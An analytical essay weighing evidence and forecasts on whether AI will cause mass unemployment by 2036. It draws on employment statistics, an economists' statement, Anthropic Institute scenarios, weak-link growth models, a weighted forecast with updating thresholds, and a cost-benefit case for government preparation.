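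Employment in computer programming has been falling in both France and the United States while the value of the industry's output rises, according to INSEE (2026), the French statistics office. We would expect this if AI were replacing some workers, but also if firms were correcting earlier over-hiring. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded in June that nobody could yet determine the total effect on jobs, because too little time had passed and firms still used AI only modestly.

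In Canada, youth employment weakened in jobs that AI barely affects as well as in jobs more exposed to it, which suggests that at least part of the decline has a cause other than AI. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

Customer service jobs are among the first that chatbots might take, because they mostly involve talking or typing to people. In American payroll data, employment has fallen among young representatives but stayed roughly stable or grown among older ones, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy research institute. SIEPR adds that other researchers have found similar drops in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

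### We Must Act Now

On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers released a short statement calling for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. Its organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Forbes (2026) later counted close to 1,800 endorsements.

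The statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and much higher living standards among the benefits. It calls for economists, governments and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build safeguards. It does not forecast how many jobs will be lost. Korinek told Lichtenberg (2026) that economists were "driving in the fog".

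Yet Brynjolfsson considers a job apocalypse unlikely. In August, a month after the statement, the new version of the payroll study reported no economy-wide displacement. He and his colleagues also noted that people's general abilities had kept them in work and raised their real wages in earlier waves of technology, though they made no prediction about AI.

Someone who gives mass unemployment a 10 percent chance over the next decade can call it unlikely and still want governments to plan for it. Engineers often build flood defences to withstand a flood with about the same chance of happening in a decade, or 1 percent in any year. The case for preparing early is stronger if the change would be fast, because new unemployment insurance or training schemes take years to set up.

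Many people can also lose their jobs without unemployment rising much. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on productivity was among the lowest, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. In the United States that is about 16 million jobs, or 1.6 million a year, while American employers already lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people a year. Most of those people find other work, and if people displaced by AI did so at the same rate, unemployment would barely rise. If the same 16 million jobs disappeared in two years instead of ten, layoffs would rise by 40 percent, and far more people would compete for each vacancy.

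## Weighing slow adoption against the claim that all jobs will soon go

Losing 16 million jobs is a long way from losing all 160 million. To judge the larger claim, suppose that "soon" means by the end of 2036 and "all" means at least 95 percent, since taken literally the claim would fail if one footballer still drew a salary. Four conditions would then have to hold by 2036:

1. AI and robots can do nearly every task that people are paid for, from drafting contracts to bathing patients.
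2. They do these tasks reliably, and for less than people would charge.
3. Firms put them to work almost everywhere, and regulators and insurers allow it.
4. Little new work appears for the people they replace.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four conditions has a 50 percent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. This kind of calculation can make almost any claim look unlikely, because splitting the claim into ten such conditions would lower the answer to about 0.1 percent.

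The conditions aren't independent, because AI that designed better AI would make them all more likely. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of such AI by 2036. If it arrives, each condition has a 90 percent chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 23 percent chance. Each condition still has an even chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is now

0.4 × 0.9⁴ + 0.6 × 0.23⁴ ≈ 0.26

If the four always occurred together, the chance would be 50 percent. Dependence can also lower the chance, for example if early job losses led governments to ban further automation.

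We can avoid the problem by estimating how likely each condition is if the ones before it have been met, and multiplying the estimates. The numbers below are rough judgements.

| Condition | Chance if the earlier ones hold |
|---|---|
| AI and robots can do nearly every task | 30% |
| They are reliable and cheaper than people | 60% |
| Firms adopt them almost everywhere | 20% |
| Little new work appears | 50% |
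| All four | about 2% |

In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, which implies less than an even chance by 2036. But that date was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, and most forecasters since 2020 have underestimated the pace of AI progress.

Wages can fall, which makes it harder for AI to be cheaper than people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and found that people might still do some of it, because computing power would go first to the work that growth depends on. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's conclusion that much of today's work "may never be automated".

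Adoption gets the lowest figure because so little time would remain. If the technology were ready in 2033 and firms already used it for a tenth of all work, reaching 95 percent by 2036 would require a speed k of about 1.7 on the S-curve. For American firms' use of AI, k has been about 0.5.

In the past, new work has always appeared. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), three in five people working in 2018 had a profession that did not exist in 1940. But AI that could do nearly every existing task could probably do most new ones as well, so this history is weaker evidence than usual that people will still find work.

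### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

AI could destroy many jobs without destroying nearly all of them. The most detailed estimate of how many is in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from Anthropic's in-house Anthropic Institute that models the American economy up to 2030. Anthropic sells AI and benefits if customers think its products are powerful, though warnings of mass unemployment also make regulation more likely. Outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it.

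The model divides workers into two groups, and AI affects the tasks of only one. That group, 62 percent of workers, consists of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, who do what Korinek and colleagues call cognitive work. The other 38 percent includes builders and cleaners.

In the middle scenario, AI can help with 30 percent of the economy's tasks in 2030, and people use it 40 percent of the times they do them. AI is then involved in 12 percent of all work. Where people use it, productivity rises by 57 percent, which is 0.45 as a natural logarithm. Labour receives 60 percent of income, so the gain in total factor productivity is roughly

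0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.03

This is Acemoglu's sum with larger inputs. Output rises by more, 8.3 percent, because AI makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment.

In the model, the effect on jobs also depends on how often AI replaces a person. In the middle scenario, AI works alone in three quarters of cases, and one new task for people appears for every four it takes over. People therefore lose a net 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 7 percent, of their tasks. Some displaced office workers have to move into other occupations, such as electrical work. Unemployment rises because changing occupations takes time and because office pay falls too slowly to keep everyone in their old work.

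| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in output, per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
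| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even so, 88 of every 100 people in the labour force have a job, compared with 96 in normal times. Pay in the other occupations is 34 percent higher than it would be without AI, because the richer economy needs more of their work.

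The model cannot show the loss of all jobs, because in it AI does not affect 38 percent of them. It excludes advanced robots and ends in 2030. It also leaves out the fall in spending when many people lose their wages at once, which would make unemployment worse. AI's effect on research is small by design, and more than one reviewer thought Korinek and colleagues had underestimated it, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* Other reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

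The unemployment figures depend heavily on how fast pay adjusts, and a low unemployment rate could coincide with a large fall in cognitive workers' pay. If their pay fell immediately, their unemployment in the extreme scenario would be 2.6 percent, but they would earn 42 percent less than without AI. If their pay adjusted very slowly, it would end up 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

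Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults how capable AI would be in 2030 and how much people would use it. The median answers implied something close to the substantial scenario, and about a tenth gave answers in line with the extreme one.

### Will AI need as long as electric motors did?

How fast firms adopt AI matters in all these scenarios, and there are several reasons to expect a shorter lag than in the past. The simplest is that software reaches users at once, whereas a factory owner had to buy motors and wiring to use electricity. But access hasn't been the main obstacle since 2022, and workers still use AI in only about 5 percent of their hours.

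AI can also do some of the work of adopting it. The rewrites of Bun and of GitHub's coding agent took weeks or months, so old software may soon be a weaker reason to delay change. But those rewrites could be checked against a working original, and few office procedures have one. OpenAI's customers can already connect an agent to their files, but few users at a typical customer do so, while the practice is common among OpenAI's own staff.

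New firms have no old processes to replace, but in the computer age they took twenty years to account for 42 percent of American jobs. AI firms could grow faster because they would need fewer employees. An insurer with 50 employees might take the customers of one with 5,000, and employment figures would show only the job losses. This is most likely where customers can switch online and least likely in hospitals.

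The boldest argument, which Patel took from Steven Byrnes, is that if experienced immigrants can start useful work almost immediately, human-level AI could too. This is a good answer to the view that firms can't absorb newcomers quickly. But immigrants learn on the job, can do physical work, and can sign contracts and be sued. Even then, the law can delay them for years. Foreign-trained doctors in the United States, for example, usually have to repeat their hospital training before they can practise alone.

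The comparison with immigrants suggests that AI able to learn like a person would spread within a few years through office work that needs no licence, but much more slowly through medicine or law. We can infer little from it about today's models, which don't learn that way.

### Weak links

Even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow, output would depend on the work AI couldn't do. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, who co-wrote the Anthropic paper, calls such work a weak link. Similarly, a faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger although almost everything else worked. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that our computers have 100 million times more transistors than those of the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

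Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, worked out what would happen if AI did part of the economy's work in unlimited quantities at no cost. If that part accounts for a share s of output, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software, which is about 2 percent of the economy, would raise output by 2 percent. Unlimited free cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise it by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value. The gain would be 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and output would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

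The answer depends heavily on σ, so the argument is only as reliable as the estimate of σ. Existing estimates are based on past technologies, and Korinek and colleagues note that they range from below one to above one. If σ is one or higher, no kind of work is essential and there is no limit.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time, with automation speeding up research. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because the author expects automation earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

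Weak links also affect who keeps their job. Jones contrasts radiologists, whose pay can rise when AI does part of their work, with Uber drivers, whose pay falls if AI does all of it. While an important step still needs people, automating the other steps makes the work people still do more valuable. Workers lose that protection when AI can do the last step, which can happen suddenly after years in which their jobs looked safe.

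Liability is a weak link that looks especially hard to remove by 2036, because somebody has to pay when an unsupervised system makes a mistake. Few insurers will cover such mistakes yet, and some laws reserve decisions for licensed people. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI-driven growth, leaves out possible rules against automating lawyers and judges, so it may overstate the speed of change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human checking will limit growth more than the cost of automation.

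The other is physical work. About 60 million Americans work in occupations that are out of AI's reach in the Anthropic model. If one robot replaced two of these workers, the country would need 30 million robots, or 3 million a year for ten years. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so factories could eventually build that many machines. But nobody yet makes a robot that can do most of these jobs, and every year of delay raises the number needed in each remaining year.

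### A forecast with weights

We can combine the arguments for long and short lags in one forecast by giving each path a weight. The table shows how many people have a job out of every 100 who want one. That number was 96 in November 2026. The 2030 figures come from the Anthropic scenarios, and the 2036 figures and the weights are assumptions.

| | Slow | Middle | Rapid | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
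| Weight | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| People with a job, 2030 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 88.1 | 95.1 |
| People with a job, 2036 | 96 | 92 | 50 | 90.2 |

The slow path gets the most weight because most of the evidence on hours saved, productivity and total employment still fits it. The rapid path gets 10 percent, a little below the 14 percent chance that economists gave to rapid AI progress by 2030, because lags and weak links could keep such AI from eliminating many jobs by 2036. A much lower figure would be hard to defend because most recent forecasts of AI's abilities have been too cautious. The 10 percent includes the 2 percent chance of losing nearly all jobs.

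On the rapid path, half of the people who want a job in 2036 don't have one. For that to happen, about three quarters of cognitive jobs would have to disappear, with no gain in other jobs.

The weighted average for 2036 is about 90 people in 100 in work, or 10 percent unemployment, but none of the paths leads to that result. Planning for it would be a mistake, because unemployment is far more likely to be 4 to 8 percent, with a small chance of 50 percent. The rapid path has a tenth of the weight but accounts for about four fifths of the expected job losses.

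Someone who gave the rapid path a 50 percent chance, the middle path 30 percent and the slow path 20 percent would expect 92 in 100 people to have jobs in 2030 and 72 in 2036. So even a forecaster who thinks a collapse is as likely as not should expect most people to be working in 2030.

### What should change the weights

The weights should change when something happens that is much more likely on one path than on another. One such event would be Americans using generative AI in at least 20 percent of their work hours by the end of 2028. Economists expected about 10 percent by 2030, or 24 percent if AI progressed rapidly. The chances of reaching 20 percent on each path are again assumptions.

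| Path | Weight now | Chance of passing 20% | Weight if it happens | Weight if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Middle | 30% | 40% | 50% | 24% |
| Rapid | 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 1% |

Each new weight is the old weight multiplied by the chance of the event on that path, scaled so that the new weights add up to 100 percent. Passing the threshold would nearly quadruple the weight on the rapid path and lower the 2036 forecast from 90 people in 100 to 77.

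Hours of use don't count the workers whom AI has replaced, so other figures are needed to measure other parts of the change.

| Observation | Latest figure | Threshold for a faster path |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on staff requests | About 16 minutes | 4 hours by the end of 2028 |
| Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed jobs | Up about 10% since 2022 | 5% below its June 2026 level |
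| Unemployment in a growing economy | 4.0% | Above 6% while output grows over 4% a year |
| Waymo's driverless cars | About 4,000 | 100,000 by the end of 2029 |

Reaching four hours would require the 80 percent horizon to double about every seven months, but it has hardly moved since March. Experienced workers matter because several things besides AI could explain the weak hiring of young people. High unemployment normally comes with a recession, so a rise in unemployment during rapid growth would be much stronger evidence that machines were replacing people. The number of driverless cars is a test of whether companies can use machines for physical work on a large scale, with permits and insurance.

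Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering forecasts of slow progress if AI either completes software projects of several weeks by itself or automates more than half of AI research. At the pace METR measured, AI could finish two-week tasks by spring 2027, at least where a program can check the result. That would raise the chance that AI can do every task, but it would be little evidence about adoption.

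We can't treat these observations as independent evidence, because one better model could push several of them past their thresholds in the same year. Most will also provide little evidence before 2028, since the three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues barely differ until after 2027.

### Preparing for an unlikely outcome

A government doesn't need to think the rapid path likely in order to prepare for it. Preparation is worth its cost C if

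p × L > C

where p is the chance of the rapid path and L is the loss that preparation would prevent. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion a year for ten years, or $100 billion in total, and would prevent $2 trillion of losses on the rapid path. It is worth having if p is above 5 percent. Losses of that size are plausible. In the extreme scenario, keeping cognitive workers' income at its level without AI would take about 9 percent of output, or some $4 trillion a year.

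The tax system and benefit offices would need years to prepare for transfers on that scale, but the scenario unfolds in less than four. For unemployment of about 10 percent, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes larger unemployment insurance, help for workers in the worst-hit industries and relief for basic needs. For much higher unemployment, it suggests new taxes, a basic income or giving people shares in companies. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that policymakers should "get ready to spend".

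The same calculation is a reason to avoid preparations that would do harm if the rapid path never happened. A faster system for paying unemployment benefits would be useful in any recession, but closing medical schools or telling students not to become radiologists would leave a country short of doctors for years if the forecast proved wrong.
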